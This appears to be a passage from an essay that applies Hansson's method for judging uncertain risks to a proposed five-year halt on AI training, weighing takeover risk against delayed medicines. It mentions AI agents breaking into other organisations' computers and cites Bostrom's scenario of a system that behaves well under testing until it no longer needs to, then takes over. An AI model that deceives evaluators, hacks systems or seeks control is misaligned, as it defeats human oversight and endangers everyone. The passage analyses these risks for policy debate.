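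Scientific evaluation can rule out some possibilities entirely. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would grow at the expense of ordinary water, which would have ended life on Earth. Hansson recalls that its alleged properties were highly implausible and that scientists soon showed it didn't exist. Nobody can dismiss AI takeover so easily, but the evidence favours some versions over others. A takeover through diamondoid factories has lost support, while one that begins with hacking has gained some from the events of 2026. The worry about chips can be quantified. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would multiply by about 390 over five years. Companies would probably buy fewer chips during a halt, but even a stock that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time.

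In the first symmetry test, on alternative effects, we check whether A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite outcome that matters at least as much. Hansson's example is a brain implant, which might be used to control a person's behaviour but might also restore movement to disabled people. For the halt, the opposite outcome might be an AI system that stops a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If we know only that physics permits both, the two possibilities cancel out. A supporter of the halt can use evidence to favour one possibility over the other, for instance that AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, and that specialised systems such as AlphaFold could do much of the work on vaccines.

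The other symmetry test, for alternative causes, is to check whether B would be just as plausible without A. Critics of nanotechnology said that it would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson answers that any useful technology might do so, including whatever governments funded in its place. An AI takeover passes this test if the alternative is that the whole world stops training, because a takeover is much less plausible without more capable systems. If only American companies stop, the result is less clear, since a system trained elsewhere could also take over.

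Hansson then judges seriousness by novelty, by whether the effects would be limited in space and time, and by interference with complex systems that are in balance, such as ecosystems. An AI takeover is serious on all three counts, including one that follows a sudden jump after the halt. Delayed medicines would be less serious by these criteria because the delay would end, although three million deaths would be terrible. Polywater would have been as serious as a takeover, but seriousness can't make up for implausibility, which is a good reason to do the scientific evaluation first.

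In hypothetical retrospection, we imagine looking back on the decision from several possible futures and judge whether it was reasonable given what people knew when they made it:

| Choice | Looking back after the systems proved dangerous | Looking back after they proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Train without restrictions | Very hard to defend, since people had warnings | Lucky, but no easier to defend |
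| Halt everywhere for five years | Easy to defend if researchers used the time well | Hard to defend to patients whose treatments came late |
| Continue, with outside testing and a fixed point at which to stop | Defensible if the tests had a good chance of catching the danger | Easy to defend |

Outside testing looks like the best choice in the table only to someone who trusts the tests. In Bostrom's scenario, the system behaves well until it no longer needs to, so the tests would find nothing. Anyone who thinks that scenario likely will prefer the halt. The exercise is also strange when the danger is extinction, because nobody would be left to look back, so we have to imagine a judge.

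### What the procedure leaves to judgement

The procedure settles some disputes by ruling out arguments whose premises science refutes and arguments that apply equally to every option. For example, "physics permits a takeover" is not by itself a reason to halt AI development, because a takeover would still be physically possible after a halt.

Hansson's method doesn't settle how plausible the surviving possibilities are. In the symmetry tests, the opposing outcome must be "not less plausible" than the one people fear, and Hansson counts this as true when nobody can tell which is more plausible. He says he doesn't want to introduce probabilities indirectly. But anyone who finds an AI takeover more plausible than AI rescuing people from a pandemic has compared two probabilities, even without giving either a number. Betz calls symmetry arguments weak and preliminary, since they compare only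 some of the possible effects and give way to fuller analysis. Hansson advises people to apply his rules flexibly and warns against any rule that excludes some kinds of relevant information in advance.

Rough probability estimates are relevant, and some decisions stay the same even when the estimates are far off. The billion-dollar programme that removes one percent of the risk is worth funding even if the skeptics' estimate of 0.02 percent is 13 times too high. The 1975 reactor forecast was wrong by the same factor, but it was too low.

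A five-year halt is different. Suppose it costs 2 trillion dollars in lost output, and the three million lives are lost because medicine is delayed. At a million dollars per life, the total cost is 5 trillion dollars. If the halt halves the risk of extinction and creates no new dangers, it is worth the cost only if that risk is above 0.125 percent. The skeptics' median estimate for deliberate extinction is about a sixth of that threshold, and the concerned group's 12 percent is almost a hundred times the threshold.
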